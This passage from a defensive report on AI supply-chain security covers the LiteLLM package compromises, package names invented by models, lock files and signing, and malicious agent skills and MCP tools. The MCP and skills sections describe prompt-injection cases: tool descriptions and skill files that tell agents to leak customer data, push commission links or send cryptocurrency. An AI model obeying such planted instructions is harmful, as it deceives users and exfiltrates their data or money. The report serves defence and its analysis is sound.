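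In LiteLLM 1.82.7, the malicious code was in the gateway's server program, so it ran only when something loaded that part. Version 1.82.8 added a .pth file, which runs when Python starts. *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor* (Singh, 2026) describes how version 1.107.0 used both a .pth file and a sitecustomize file, which also runs at startup. The .pth file started a program that stole credentials. The sitecustomize file started a background process that looked up a server address every hour, ran the stealer again, and could download and run more code.

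Suppose an analyst at the insurer installs LiteLLM, decides against it, and the next day runs an old script that forecasts claims. The script does not use LiteLLM, but starting it runs the stealer. A separate Python environment for each project would have kept the script from running the stealer. The analyst's files would still have been exposed if anything had started Python in the LiteLLM environment, because the stealer has the analyst's permissions.

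| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious versions | 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | 1.107.0 |
| Original weakness | Unpinned scanner with access to publishing credentials | Unrevoked master key |
| Who published the release | The attackers, directly to PyPI | LiteLLM's own pipeline |
| Official container image | Clean | Malicious |
| What the malware collected | Environment variables, SSH keys (used to log in to servers), cloud credentials, Kubernetes tokens, database passwords, cryptocurrency wallets | SSH keys, cloud credentials, build-system secrets, browser passwords, tokens for AI tools, provider keys from LiteLLM's database |
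| Further access | A permanent backdoor, and an attempt to spread to every machine in a Kubernetes cluster | An hourly connection that could deliver new code |

The spread through Kubernetes in March relied on starting containers with almost unlimited rights over each host, as HiddenLayer describes. In October, the theft of provider keys from LiteLLM's database was the greater danger for a company like the insurer.

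A smaller attack between the two shows why it matters when malware runs. On 11 May 2026 the security company Aikido found malicious versions of more than 170 JavaScript packages and two Python packages. One was version 2.4.6 of mistralai, the library that the French AI company Mistral provides for using its models. Its malware ran only when the library was imported. LiteLLM was unaffected because it sends requests directly to Mistral's service and never loads the library. Anyone who had installed mistralai 2.4.6 but not yet imported it was probably safe too, whereas installing LiteLLM 1.107.0 was unsafe even without importing it.

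### Package names that a model invented

Language models invent package names as well as repository names. If an attacker has registered an invented name, a programmer who installs the packages the model's code requires will get the attacker's package without seeing an error. This attack is called slopsquatting, after typosquatting.

In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025) measured how often models recommend packages that do not exist. They had 16 models write 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code and checked the packages against the registries. On average, 5.2% of the packages recommended by commercial models did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. The models invented 205,474 different names. When the team repeated a sample of the prompts ten times each, 43% of the invented names appeared every time. An attacker can therefore ask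 a popular model the same questions as its users and register the names that recur.

The models in that study date from 2024 or earlier, so its rates probably overstate the problem for current ones. Trend Micro, a security company, found in 2025 that coding agents that could look things up while working invented fewer package names than models alone, but still invented some. Agents also give mistakes a new way to spread. In January 2026 Charlie Eriksen of Aikido described an invented JavaScript package, react-codeshift, whose name had been copied into more than 200 code repositories through instructions written for agents. Eriksen registered the name before an attacker could.

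A 2024 experiment shows that people install such packages. Bar Lanyado of Lasso Security noticed that models often recommended a Python package called huggingface-cli, although the real tool comes in a package with a different name. Lanyado uploaded an empty package under the invented name, and it was downloaded more than 30,000 times in three months. As with other download counts, many of these downloads may have been automated.

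The insurer can configure its installers to fetch packages only from an internal registry and have a person approve each new package name. The reviewer should find the package through the documentation of the project it supposedly belongs to, because being listed on PyPI doesn't show that it is genuine.

### Locking packages and images

A lock file lists every package that a program needs, including the dependencies of its dependencies, with an exact version and a hash of each file. The installer computes the hash of each file it downloads and stops if it doesn't match the one in the lock file. PyPI points out that the output of the common command `pip freeze` is not a lock file, because it contains versions but no hashes.

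Few users seem to have had this protection in March. LiteLLM normally has about 1,700 installs a minute. During the 152 minutes of the attack, the malicious versions were downloaded more than 119,000 times, or about 780 times a minute. From these figures, PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of all LiteLLM installs were fetching whatever version was newest. Hnyk's analysis also found 2,337 packages that depended on LiteLLM, 88% of which allowed the malicious versions. The insurer could pin every package it chose itself and still receive a hijacked one through a dependency, so the lock file has to cover all dependencies too.

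Container images need the same treatment. A tag such as "latest" can point to a different image every day, while a digest, a hash of the image's contents, always identifies the same one. Anyone who started LiteLLM's "main-stable" image from the registry during the October attack could get the malicious version unless their deployment specified the digest of an earlier image.

A lock file preserves whatever version the team chose. If a programmer had updated the lock file at noon on 21 October, it would have recorded the hash of the malicious package, and every later installation would have accepted that package as correct. Locking therefore doesn't settle when it is safest to move to a new version.

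### Waiting before an update

The Python installers pip and uv have a setting that ignores releases younger than a chosen age. PyPI recommends this setting, which it calls a "dependency cooldown", and gives three days as an example.

Suppose the insurer does not use a lock file and builds a new gateway image every day at noon UTC. On 21 October, the build would have installed LiteLLM 1.107.0, which was 21 minutes old. With a one-day delay on new releases, the installer would have considered only those uploaded before noon on 20 October and picked an older, clean version. By noon on 22 October, the malicious version would have been old enough to install, but PyPI had removed it more than 22 hours earlier.

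A four-hour delay before installing new releases would have been enough here. The October release was on PyPI for 1 hour 44 minutes and the March releases for about two and a half hours. A malicious version of telnyx, another package hijacked in March, was available for 3 hours 42 minutes. A longer delay protects against more of the attacks that people take longer to notice, but no practical delay covers all of them. The XZ Utils backdoor was public for about five weeks in 2024 before an engineer discovered it.

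Delaying installation can help even if everyone does it, because security companies now inspect new releases as they appear and don't need ordinary users to become victims first. One company reported the October attack within half an hour. If everyone waited three days, some discoveries might still come three days later, since it was a user with a malfunctioning computer who raised the alarm in March.

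The more serious objection to a delay is that it also holds back urgent fixes. LiteLLM (2026) argues that AI has made this problem worse, because anyone can give a model the old and new versions of a program and ask which flaw the changes repair. The company now assumes that attacks start when it publishes a release, whereas they used to start when it published the advisory. On this view, a team that waits three days to install a fix is exposed during that time to attackers who can already identify the flaw.

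In October, LiteLLM tried to avoid the problem by secretly giving its customers a fix before publishing it. The fix repaired a critical flaw that affected only deployments with an enterprise licence. LiteLLM finished it on 6 October, put the corrected version in a private registry, and tried to notify every customer. It published the fix on 27 October, a week later than planned. The engineers had to build and test each release twice, and reaching all the customers was even harder. LiteLLM has since opened a permanent private registry, but when it announced the plan, it was still considering how to include users of the free version.

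The two goals conflicted during those three weeks. LiteLLM was publishing fixes unusually often and had relaxed its approval rule for releases to keep up. After the attack, The Hacker News' *LiteLLM Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Delivering Credential Stealer and Backdoor* (2026) relayed a recommendation to pin version 1.106.2. That version was free of malware, but it lacked the fix for the enterprise flaw, which came in 1.106.5. An enterprise customer who followed the advice and then stopped looking for updates would have stayed exposed to that flaw.

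How long to wait therefore depends on the kind of update:

- **Routine updates** can wait three days or more, since a new feature is rarely worth the risk.
- **A fix for a flaw that strangers can reach** should go in on the day it appears, if the gateway faces the internet. The insurer can install that one version, test it first on a machine without real keys, and keep the delay for everything else.
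- **A fix for a flaw that only employees could exploit** can usually wait a day. Meanwhile the insurer can restrict access to the affected function.

Dependabot and Renovate, two programs that propose updates automatically, already skip the delay for security updates by default, but they generally identify these updates from published advisories. If LiteLLM is right about the timing, someone also has to read the release notes of the few programs that receive outside traffic.

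### What a signature proves

To sign a file, a publisher computes its hash and transforms the hash with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key signed exactly those bytes. Checking the signature therefore reveals any later change to the file, such as one made by someone who has broken into the registry, but it doesn't show whether the file was clean when the publisher signed it.

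After the March attack, LiteLLM began using a tool called Cosign to sign its container images with a stored key. In October, LiteLLM's pipeline signed malicious software in the same way as any other release. Even a careful check by a customer would have found the signature valid, because the pipeline had signed the image.

A stored key has another weakness, which is that someone can steal it. Keyless signing removes that danger by using a new key for each release:

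1. The pipeline asks the service it runs on, such as GitHub, for a short-lived statement of which workflow (automated job) is running.
2. A certificate authority checks the statement and issues a certificate that links this workflow to a temporary key. In Sigstore, the free signing service that Meiklejohn and colleagues want model publishers to use, the certificate is valid for ten minutes.
3. The pipeline signs the release, and a public log records the signature.
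4. The pipeline discards the key.
5. The user checks the signature and compares the workflow's name with the one they expected.

The comparison in step 5 is essential because anyone can obtain a certificate for their own workflow. For LiteLLM, Releasebot's *liteLLM Release Notes* (2026) shows that users should expect the release workflow on the main branch of BerriAI/project-releaser.

Keyless signing would probably not have stopped the October attack, because the attacker controlled the pipeline that was entitled to sign. They did not need to steal a signing key, and the certificate would have named the genuine workflow. Keyless signing does prevent an attacker from using a stolen key on another machine, possibly months later.

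### Build records

A build record, also called provenance, is a signed statement of how a file was built, typically including the workflow, the source repository and the exact commit. SLSA, a widely used set of security levels for building software, defines a common format for these records. PyPI accepts a similar statement, called an attestation, from projects that use Trusted Publishing. This method replaces long-lived publishing passwords with short-lived tokens for one approved workflow.

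If a project routinely publishes attestations, a release that an attacker uploads directly stands out because it has none. LiteLLM adopted Trusted Publishing only after the March attack, so a missing attestation was not unusual at the time.

In October, a record that named only the workflow would have looked normal. A record that also named the pipeline's source repository could have exposed the attack, because the repository's name contained an extra hyphen. A person might well miss the hyphen, but a program that compares the name with an expected value would catch it. The insurer should therefore record the expected workflow and source repository for each important component and automatically reject anything that does not match.

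The most direct check is to compare the package with the public source, as Singh did for version 1.107.0. The release did not match the commit its version tag pointed to, but it closely matched a later one, except for five edited files and the hidden malware. Four of the edits were harmless and also occurred in genuine releases. The fifth added one line that made the build tool include an extra folder, which was missing from the published source archive. A reviewer therefore has to judge which differences matter, as with chat templates, but three unexplained files that run at startup are easy to notice in the finished package.

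Some projects go further with reproducible builds, in which building the same source with the same tools always produces an identical file. An independent party can then rebuild the file and compare it with the published one, without trusting the build pipeline. Making builds reproducible takes considerable work, particularly for programs with compiled code, which now include LiteLLM.

| Check | What a correct result proves | March attack | October attack |
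|---|---|---|---|
| Lock file with hashes | The files are the ones the team recorded | Blocks it, unless the team refreshed the lock during the attack | Same |
| Signature with a stored key | Someone with the key signed these bytes | Not yet in use | Passes |
| Keyless signature | The named workflow signed these bytes | Not yet in use | Would probably pass |
| Build record | Which workflow built the file, and often from which source | Would be missing | Passes, unless the record names the look-alike repository and someone checks it |
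| Comparison with public source | The package contains what the source suggests | Exposes it | Exposes it |

### Signatures for models

A model usually consists of many files, so signing only the weights would leave changes to the chat template or configuration undetected. Google's signing library computes a hash for every file in the model's folder, lists the hashes in a manifest, and signs the manifest. If someone alters the chat template after signing, verification fails even if the weights are untouched.

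Quantization changes the weights, so the lab's signature does not cover the volunteer's GGUF file. The volunteer can sign the new file, but that signature only proves who published it. If the insurer converts the model in-house, it can check the lab's signature first and then sign the converted file. Its model servers can then reject any file without the insurer's signature.

A build record for a model can name the training code and datasets, but a customer can seldom repeat the training to confirm it.

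### Bills of materials

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a list of the components in a product, usually with their versions, suppliers and hashes. The two main formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, can also describe models and datasets. An SBOM lets a company find a component quickly, but it doesn't prove that any component is safe.

On the afternoon of 21 October, the insurer needed to know whether it had LiteLLM 1.107.0 anywhere. An SBOM for each container image, listing the packages inside, makes that a single search. Otherwise, somebody has to look inside every image and laptop, and may forget the agent framework that installed LiteLLM as a dependency. The SBOM should come from the finished image, because a list of the packages the programmers requested leaves out any the installer added.

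The insurer also needs to keep old SBOMs. If its noon build had installed the malicious version and the next day's build had replaced it, the current SBOM would not list that version, even though the stealer had already run. With a dated SBOM for each image and a record of where the image ran, the insurer can tell which credentials it has to replace.

An SBOM can be incomplete or wrong, and an attacker who controls the pipeline can control the SBOM it produces. In October, even an accurate SBOM would have listed "LiteLLM 1.107.0", which looked like an ordinary new release until the compromise was reported.

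### What LiteLLM changed

After March, LiteLLM rebuilt its pipeline to separate testing, security scanning and publishing, so that a malicious scanner could no longer read the publishing credentials. Dholakia's *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM* also lists Trusted Publishing, image signatures, and version tags on Docker Hub that nobody can change after publication. LiteLLM added SLSA build records, which it hoped would let users confirm that a release came from the company.

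These changes were sensible and closed the route that the March attackers had used. They did not help in October because the attacker now controlled the pipeline, and nearly all of the changes protected the path from the pipeline to the user. The approval rule for the release repository came closest to stopping the attack. It forced the attacker to use the owner's token openly, but this happened at three in the morning, when nobody was watching for it.

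During the October incident, LiteLLM removed all but one member from its GitHub organisation and began revoking all its tokens, including those it had no reason to think were stolen. It replaced its image-signing key on 23 October and moved to keyless signing on 15 November, starting with version 1.111.0-dev.3. The security company Trail of Bits has reviewed the code, and LiteLLM is publishing the resulting fixes over several weeks.

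The review and the new signatures are useful, but the October attack called for more basic controls. A token limited to proposing changes would have kept the attacker from reaching the release pipeline through the Agent Platform, and revoking one key in May would have kept them out altogether. A customer can't check from outside whether a supplier has taken either step. The insurer can ask who can override the supplier's release rules, whether any automated tool holds that person's credentials, and how quickly the supplier would notice an override at night.

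### Government guidance

American, British, Australian and New Zealand agencies issued joint advice on AI data security in May 2025. It recommends tracking where data comes from, checking hashes when storing or moving it, and using digital signatures to confirm authorised changes. The advice covers data used to train and run AI systems, so the insurer can apply it to the documents its chatbot uses as well as to downloaded datasets.

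In August 2025, CISA published a draft update to the minimum contents of an SBOM. The draft adds a hash for each component, the name of the tool that made the SBOM, and the stage at which the tool made it. These additions would help in a case like LiteLLM's, where it matters whether the SBOM describes the requested packages or the finished image.

In January 2026 the White House budget office withdrew the rule that US federal agencies must collect a standard security declaration from software makers. Each agency now decides what assurance it needs and may still ask for a software bill of materials (SBOM).

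Under the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, makers of digital products have had to report actively exploited flaws since 11 September 2026. From 11 December 2027 they must also draw up an SBOM, but it need only cover top-level dependencies, the components the maker chose directly. A product that contained LiteLLM through an agent framework could meet that minimum without listing LiteLLM. The insurer should therefore use its contracts to ask suppliers for a full list of components.

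## Connecting tools, plugins and agent skills

An insurer's chatbot can look up claims and write letters because somebody connected tools to it. An agent tool or plugin is software, so it needs the same lock files and build checks as any other package. Unlike an ordinary package, it also comes with text that the model reads and may follow as instructions.

### What happens when an agent gains a tool

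Under the Model Context Protocol (2025) specification, a tool reaches the model like this:

1. The client, the part of the chatbot that manages connections, starts an MCP server on its own machine or connects to one elsewhere.
2. The client asks which tools the server offers. The server returns each tool's name, its description and the inputs it expects.
3. The client adds this information to the model's context, the text the model works from.
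4. When an employee asks about a claim, the model picks a tool and fills in the inputs. The client sends the request to the server.
5. The server does the work with whatever permissions it has, and the client passes the result back to the model.
6. If the tools change later, the server can notify the client, which then fetches the new list.

The description of the insurer's claims tool might be "Looks up a claim by its number". If the tool's developer adds an instruction to include the customer's bank details in every request, the model may comply, and the employee will see only a normal answer. A server can also attach labels called annotations, for example to mark a tool as read-only. These can be false, so the specification requires clients to distrust annotations unless they come from a server they trust.

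When a task calls for a skill, the agent reads the skill's instructions, usually in a file called SKILL.md, and follows them using its own permissions.

An approval covers a tool only as it was when it was approved. Afterwards, the server can return a different description on the client's next request, an update can replace the program, and someone can give the agent access to another database.

Connecting a second tool can also make the first one more dangerous. The project's blog, Model Context Protocol (2026), points out that users often combine tools from several servers, so the risk depends on the whole session. A tool that reads customer records and a tool that sends letters are each fairly harmless alone. If an agent has both and also reads emails from strangers, one email with hidden instructions could make it mail the records to an attacker.

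### Malicious code in a working tool

ClawHub is the official skill market for OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that became very popular in early 2026. The security company Koi (2026) found two skills there, better-polymarket and polymarket-all-in-one, that searched a betting site as promised. Their search function also contained a command, around line 180 of the code, that gave the attacker remote control of the user's machine. Installing the skills was harmless because the command ran only when the user searched, so a reviewer who checked only the installation steps would have missed it.

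A skill may download its harmful code rather than contain it. Tencent's *We Scanned 50,000 Skills* (2026) describes a "distributed state recovery tool" that passed ClawHub's checks. It downloaded data from a server, decoded it and loaded it with pickle, so whoever ran the server could run any code on the user's machine. The server was offline when Tencent investigated, so Tencent simulated its replies. The script was called poc.py, and "poc" is a common abbreviation for "proof of concept", so it may have been an experiment. Even so, the case shows that the checks could miss a complete remote-control program.

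Directories of MCP servers are not much stricter. In *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains*, the security company OX Security reports getting a malicious test server into nine of the 11 directories it tried.

### Hidden instructions

Some skills cause harm without containing malware. Unit 42 examined money-radar, a ClawHub skill that offered advice on banks, brokers and cryptocurrency exchanges to users in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. Its instructions required the agent to download a list of about 60 products before answering any financial question, and always to use the links in that list. The links earned the publisher a commission, but to a user who asked for the best broker, the answer looked like independent advice.

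The publisher could change the list at any time without touching the skill, so pinning the skill would not have kept the advice from changing. Another skill, letssendit, instructed agents to send cryptocurrency to its operator's wallet as part of a scheme to inflate the price of a new token. Antivirus programs detect little in either skill because the harmful part is an instruction in ordinary language.

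### A clean skill altered later

In August 2026 Zenity's *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* described a campaign on skills.sh, a skill registry run by the cloud company Vercel. The attacker imitated Paperclip, a popular AI tool that comes with its own skills:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 July 2026 | The attacker registers a look-alike domain and GitHub organisation, and copies Paperclip's entire source code |
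| 5 July | The copied skills appear on skills.sh, identical to the genuine ones |
| 6 July | The attacker adds malicious code to the copied program but leaves the skills clean |
| 11 July | The attacker adds a malicious setup guide to the skills, which rank eighth on the site's trending list that day |
| 2 August | Vercel and GitHub remove the skills and repositories within 12 hours of Zenity's report |

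The setup guide instructed agents to download and run a program that searched more than 100 locations for passwords, keys and cloud credentials. The main skill files still described ordinary tasks and referred agents to the guide only when Paperclip needed installing or starting. Several skills linked to it through another skill. Splitting instructions into files that an agent opens as needed is normal practice, so the arrangement did not look odd, but a reviewer had to follow every reference to find the command.

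A team that had kept its own copy from 5 July would have had clean skills throughout. A three-day waiting period works well for PyPI packages but would not have protected a team that installed the skills in late July, because waiting helps only if somebody inspects new releases in the meantime. The malicious skills stayed up for 22 days, while outsiders spotted the same attacker's two PyPI packages much sooner, one in under two hours and the other within an hour.

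By 2 August skills.sh showed more than 1.7 million installs for the family. Like model downloads, these installs include repeats by the same user. Zenity's figure also adds up the counters of several skills that shared a repository and referred to one another, and it includes installs from before 11 July, when the setup guide was still clean. Even after that date, installing a skill did not run the malware, because the agent had to follow the setup guide or run the altered program. However, the figure leaves out copies that people made in other repositories. Zenity does not know how many people lost data.

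TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that, besides this campaign, Zenity found dozens of other malicious or dangerous skills. It also found hundreds of package names that someone had reserved but left empty, presumably for later use.

### Flaws in the connecting software

A legitimate tool can still be dangerous if the software that connects it to the agent has a flaw. The best-known early examples, both from 2025, are flaws in mcp-remote and MCP Inspector. mcp-remote lets clients that support only local MCP servers use remote ones. JFrog found that a malicious server could run commands on the user's machine by sending mcp-remote a specially written web address during login. MCP Inspector is the MCP project's tool for testing servers. Its background program accepted requests without checking who sent them, so a malicious website open in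 the developer's browser could use it to run commands.

In 2026 OX Security published a list of ten further entries, nearly all involving software that let an attacker choose the command used to start an MCP server. The list includes the gateway LiteLLM. Some of the others are in the table, with the status OX gave at publication:

| CVE | Software | What an attacker could do | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
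| CVE-2025-6514 | mcp-remote 0.0.5 to 0.1.15 | Run commands on the machine of anyone who connects to the attacker's server | 0.1.16 |
| CVE-2025-49596 | MCP Inspector before 0.14.1 | Run commands on a developer's machine through a web page | 0.14.1 |
| CVE-2026-30615 | Windsurf, a code editor with an AI agent | Make the agent add a malicious server to its own settings, which then starts | Reported, no fix listed |
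| CVE-2026-30624 | Agent Zero, an agent framework | Run commands without logging in | Reported, no fix listed |
| CVE-2026-30625 | Upsonic, an agent framework | Get round a list of permitted commands | Warning only |
| CVE-2026-26015 | DocsGPT, a document assistant | Intercept a request and change the connection type to one that runs commands | Patched |

OX lists only three of the ten as patched. That may have changed, and the list contains at least one mistake, assigning CVE-2026-33224 to two unrelated products. Operators should check each product's current advisory.

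OX Security calls the Windsurf attack "zero-click", which is a slight overstatement. In its technical account of the research, *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains*, the victim first visits the attacker's website and copies a prompt from it. Windsurf then changes its settings and starts the malicious server without asking the victim.

### Counting malicious skills on ClawHub

When ClawHub opened, anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish a skill. The first malicious one appeared on 27 January 2026, according to *ClawHavoc*, a report by the Chinese antivirus company Antiy. In most of those that followed, the instructions listed a required helper program that was actually malware. On macOS it was usually Atomic Stealer, which criminals rent out for $500 to $1,000 a month. On Windows the malware came in a password-protected archive, which antivirus programs can't scan. Koi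 named the campaign ClawHavoc.

Published counts of the malicious skills range from 341 to 1,184. The security company Acronis put the number at 575, according to Cyber Security News' *Hackers Leveraged Hugging Face and ClawHub With 575+ Malicious Skills*. SecurityWeek's *Hugging Face, ClawHub Abused for Malware Distribution* rounds this to "close to 600".

| Team | Date in 2026 | What the team counted | Result |
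|---|---|---|---|
| Koi | 1 February | Malicious skills among all 2,857 then on ClawHub | 341 |
| Antiy | 5 February | Malicious packages in ClawHub's historical repository, including removed ones | 1,184 |
| Koi | 16 February | Malicious skills found so far, with more than 10,700 on the market | 824 |
| Acronis | May | Skills from 13 accounts that delivered trojans, cryptocurrency miners or credential stealers | 575 |

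Antiy's and Acronis's totals differ by 609, and two ClawHub accounts make up 534 of that difference. Antiy attributes 677 packages to hightower6eu and 390 to sakaen736jih, while Acronis attributes 334 and 199 skills to them. Antiy's number is almost exactly double for both accounts, possibly because it counted an average of two packages, such as two versions, for each skill, though neither report confirms this. Acronis also counted three months later, after ClawHub had removed many of the skills.

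Koi's first count found 341 malicious skills on ClawHub, about 12% of the total, and 335 of them seemed to come from one campaign. This count is the most useful for judging the risk at the time because it covers the whole market on one date and the researcher Oren Yomtov checked every finding. By 16 February the number of malicious skills had more than doubled, but their share had fallen below 8% because the market had grown even faster.

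The number of victims is much less certain. Tencent gives 247,693 installations, but ClawHub's counter was unreliable. In March the security company Silverfort showed that anyone could inflate a skill's download count without logging in. It pushed a test skill to first place in its category, and VPN Central's *ClawHub flaw let attackers fake download counts and push a malicious skill* reports about 3,900 executions in six days. Some of the skill's users were agents, which tend to choose the most downloaded skill when they search for one themselves. Sources also differ on how the attackers published their skills. Tencent says they used 12 "compromised" publisher accounts, while Antiy says they registered as developers themselves, which would make the skills malicious rather than hijacked.

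After ClawHavoc, ClawHub began checking skills with VirusTotal, pattern matching and a language model. This removed most of the crude attacks. Between February and May, Unit 42 still found five malicious skills that users could download. One of them, omnicogg, had a malicious command at the start of a text file, followed by 22 megabytes of filler that made the file too large for many scanners. JFrog had exposed omnicogg in March, yet it was still available in mid-May. ClawHub deleted all five after Unit 42 reported them, and in June it added a scanner from NVIDIA.

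### Academic surveys

Academic audits of ClawHub also produce very different results. *ClawdPwned* evaluated 2,556 skills against the OWASP LLM Top 10, a standard list of risks in language-model applications, and identified 49 (1.9%) as likely malicious. *SkillProbe*, from a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, audited 2,500 skills. According to Tencent, more than 90% of the highly downloaded skills failed.

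The two results measure different things. A skill can fail a strict audit by requesting more access than it needs or handling a password carelessly, while "likely malicious" implies intent. The 90% figure also covers only popular skills, and it shows that popularity is no better a guide to safety for skills than it is for models.

"Likely malicious" is a judgement, and its reliability depends on how often the auditors flag harmless skills by mistake. If they had wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless skills, about 25 of the 49 would be false alarms. Koi avoided much of this uncertainty because most of its findings pointed to the same malware, which its researchers then downloaded and analysed. Tencent's summary of SkillProbe gives neither the criteria for failing nor an error rate, so the 90% is a poor basis for estimating how many skills would harm a user.

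Tencent's own scan reports that 27,818 of nearly 50,000 skills, or 74.6%, ask for network access, but 27,818 is only about 56% of 50,000. The 74.6% figure fits a total of about 37,300 skills, so Tencent may have left out skills that declare no permissions. At either rate, requests for network access are so common that they are hardly a warning sign.

### Is running local commands a flaw in MCP?

An MCP client can start a local server through a connection called stdio by running a command from its settings as a new program on the same machine. OX Security argues that this is a serious flaw in the protocol's official software libraries. The libraries run any command they receive, even one unrelated to MCP, and report an error only afterwards. A developer who lets users set the command therefore gives them control of the machine, and the libraries include no warning about this.

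Anthropic, which created MCP and donated it to a Linux Foundation body in December 2025, declined to change the design. It told OX that stdio "does represent a secure default", as quoted in flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*. LangChain, whose agent framework works the same way, replied that application developers must check input from untrusted sources. Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* similarly argues that anyone who runs a local server has already let its code run, so stdio gives a malicious server nothing it didn't already have. The policy adds that stdio "is not a sandbox" and leaves isolation to whoever deploys the server.

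The maintainers are right about the ordinary case, in which a programmer decides to run a local claims server. The client has to start a program, and checking the command can't show whether that program is malicious. The danger arises when someone else can choose the command. OX ran commands on six live platforms where this was possible. In LangFlow, a tool for building AI applications, anyone could choose the command without logging in, and OX found more than 915 copies of LangFlow reachable from the internet. These flaws are in the applications, and each needs its own fix.

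OX has the stronger argument about defaults. Many teams made the same mistake independently, which suggests that it is easy to make with this library. OX proposed that developers fix the permitted commands in advance and let users choose only among those, or at least that developers have to set an option with "unsafe" in its name. PyTorch's developers took a similar step when they made restricted loading the default for pickle files.

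However, a list of permitted programs would not be enough. Flowise, another tool for building agents, already had one, and OX bypassed it in a single step by using a permitted program to run other commands. The list has to specify the whole command, including its options.

OX's headline figures, 150 million downloads and up to 200,000 vulnerable servers, are a poor guide to how many systems an attacker could take over. Most downloads presumably went to people who never let outsiders edit their settings.

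Both sides accept that starting a local server means running code. A proposal to the Model Context Protocol project describes clients with "one-click" installation that run the command without showing it to the user. According to Cantina, a security company, the project's own guidance calls for explicit consent, visible commands and a sandbox. The insurer can require all three while the dispute continues.

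### Reviewing a tool before and after approval

The insurer can use the same procedure for its claims server and its letter-writing skill:

1. **Find the publisher and read every file.** The link should come from the website of the product the tool belongs to. For a skill, the reviewer follows each reference to another file and looks for commands, web addresses and requests to install something else. For an MCP server, the reviewer also reads the command that starts it and the descriptions it sends to the model.
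2. **Write down what the tool needs, and allow only that.** The claims server needs to read certain columns of one database. It doesn't need to change records, run other programs or contact the internet. It should run in a container that enforces these limits, because the tool's own annotations don't.
3. **Give each tool its own credentials.** The claims server gets a database account that nothing else uses, so the insurer can cancel it without disrupting other systems. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* forbids servers to accept access tokens issued for a different service, partly because the logs would then show the wrong identity. A skill has no identity of its own, so the insurer should run it in a separate agent that holds only the credentials the letters require.
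4. **Pin the version and keep a copy.** For a package this means a lock file with hashes, and for a skill an internal copy of the whole folder. Automatic updates stay off. If the tool downloads instructions or code while running, as money-radar did, the pin doesn't cover them, and the insurer should refuse the tool or block the download.
5. **Record the tool list and compare it at every connection.** The client stores a hash of the names, descriptions and inputs that the reviewer approved, and disables the server if they change. It can't rely on the server's change notices, because a dishonest server need not send any.
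6. **Keep a person in control of consequential actions.** The Model Context Protocol (2025) specification recommends that somebody always be able to refuse a tool's request. Asking about every database lookup would soon teach employees to click "yes" without reading. The chatbot should ask before it sends a letter or changes a payment, and show the recipient and the full text.
7. **Review again after any change.** A new version, a changed description, a new permission or a new owner cancels the old approval. So does connecting another tool to the same agent, because the combination may let private data out even if neither tool could do so alone.

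The procedure works less well for a remote MCP server, which runs on its publisher's machines. The insurer can compare the server's tool descriptions but can't pin its code, so the publisher can change what a tool does without changing its description. A remote server should receive only data that the insurer is willing to give the publisher directly. A local server is the better choice for the claims database.

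## Patching model servers, gateways and workflow platforms

Software that the insurer has pinned, verified and reviewed can still contain accidental bugs. These bugs are most dangerous in programs that answer requests over a network. On an AI platform, these programs include the model server, the gateway, and workflow platforms such as Langflow, where users assemble AI applications from ready-made steps.

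According to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026), more than 100,000 vulnerabilities had been recorded that year by mid-November. Attackers exploit about 1.4% of them, or roughly 1,400. An operator therefore has to fix a few flaws very quickly and can leave most others for a routine update.

Many of the urgent flaws come from simple errors in controlling who may do what. The security company FireCompass (2026) found that failures of authentication and access control, rather than memory errors, were the common pattern among the ten flaws that CISA added to its KEV catalog between 31 August and 6 September 2026, appearing in seven of them.

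### Missing login checks

A server with this kind of flaw acts on a request without checking who sent it. Anyone who can reach the server can then use it and, in the worst case, run their own programs on it. The fix is to check the sender's identity at every address where the server accepts requests, and to refuse any request that fails the check.

LiteLLM gives its users access to MCP servers through an address with separate login code. Some users log in there with a token from an outside service such as GitHub, and LiteLLM can't check these tokens itself. The code assumed that any token that wasn't a valid LiteLLM key came from such a service, and let the request through. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) showed that any invented token would therefore open a session (CVE-2026-59822), in which an intruder could use every MCP server that the operator had opened to all users. LiteLLM's documentation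 recommends that setting for low-risk tools such as internal knowledge bases, which many companies would not want a stranger to read.

CISA added the flaw and six others to its KEV catalog on 2 September 2026 (eSecurity Planet, *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure*, 2026). Wiz, where Shriki works, also recorded attacks on its decoy servers.

The company Anyscale denies that there is a flaw in Ray, its framework for spreading AI work across many machines. Ray accepted programs to run from anyone who could reach it (CVE-2023-48022, CVSS 9.8). The CVE record includes Anyscale's objection that Ray is not intended for use outside a strictly controlled network. In March 2024 the security company Oligo reported that attackers had been using exposed Ray servers for about seven months to steal credentials and mine cryptocurrency. It also found that some scanners didn't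 report the flaw because its CVE was disputed. Oligo described a second campaign in November 2025.

Anyscale is right that a job system exists to run programs, but an operator who relies on a private network has to make sure it is private. Ray 2.52.0 introduced an optional login token, which gives some protection if the network is misconfigured.

### How many gateways are open to strangers

Shriki's team scanned 3,074 internet-reachable LiteLLM gateways and found that 9.6% of them, about 295, either accepted LiteLLM's default master key or required no login. A gateway with no login configured gave every visitor administrator access until LiteLLM changed this behavior.

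The count covers one product at one point in time and leaves out gateways on internal networks. Some of the 295 may be decoys that other researchers set up. The count also doesn't show how many of the open gateways held valuable keys. But it does show how operators configure their gateways, which download figures can't. The insurer can run the same check on its own gateway by trying to reach it from outside the company network without a key.

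### Unsafe deserialization between servers

A large model may run on several machines that exchange data. If the program receiving messages on one machine unpacks them with pickle, anyone who can send it a message can run code on that machine, as in the LeRobot case.

The model server vLLM had a flaw (CVE-2025-32444, CVSS 10.0) in its optional connection to Mooncake, a system for sharing a model's intermediate results between machines. The connection accepted messages on every network the machine was connected to, not just the private one linking the GPU machines. Servers that didn't use Mooncake weren't vulnerable to it, so a scanner that checks only the version number will report many vLLM servers that attackers could not have exploited through this flaw.

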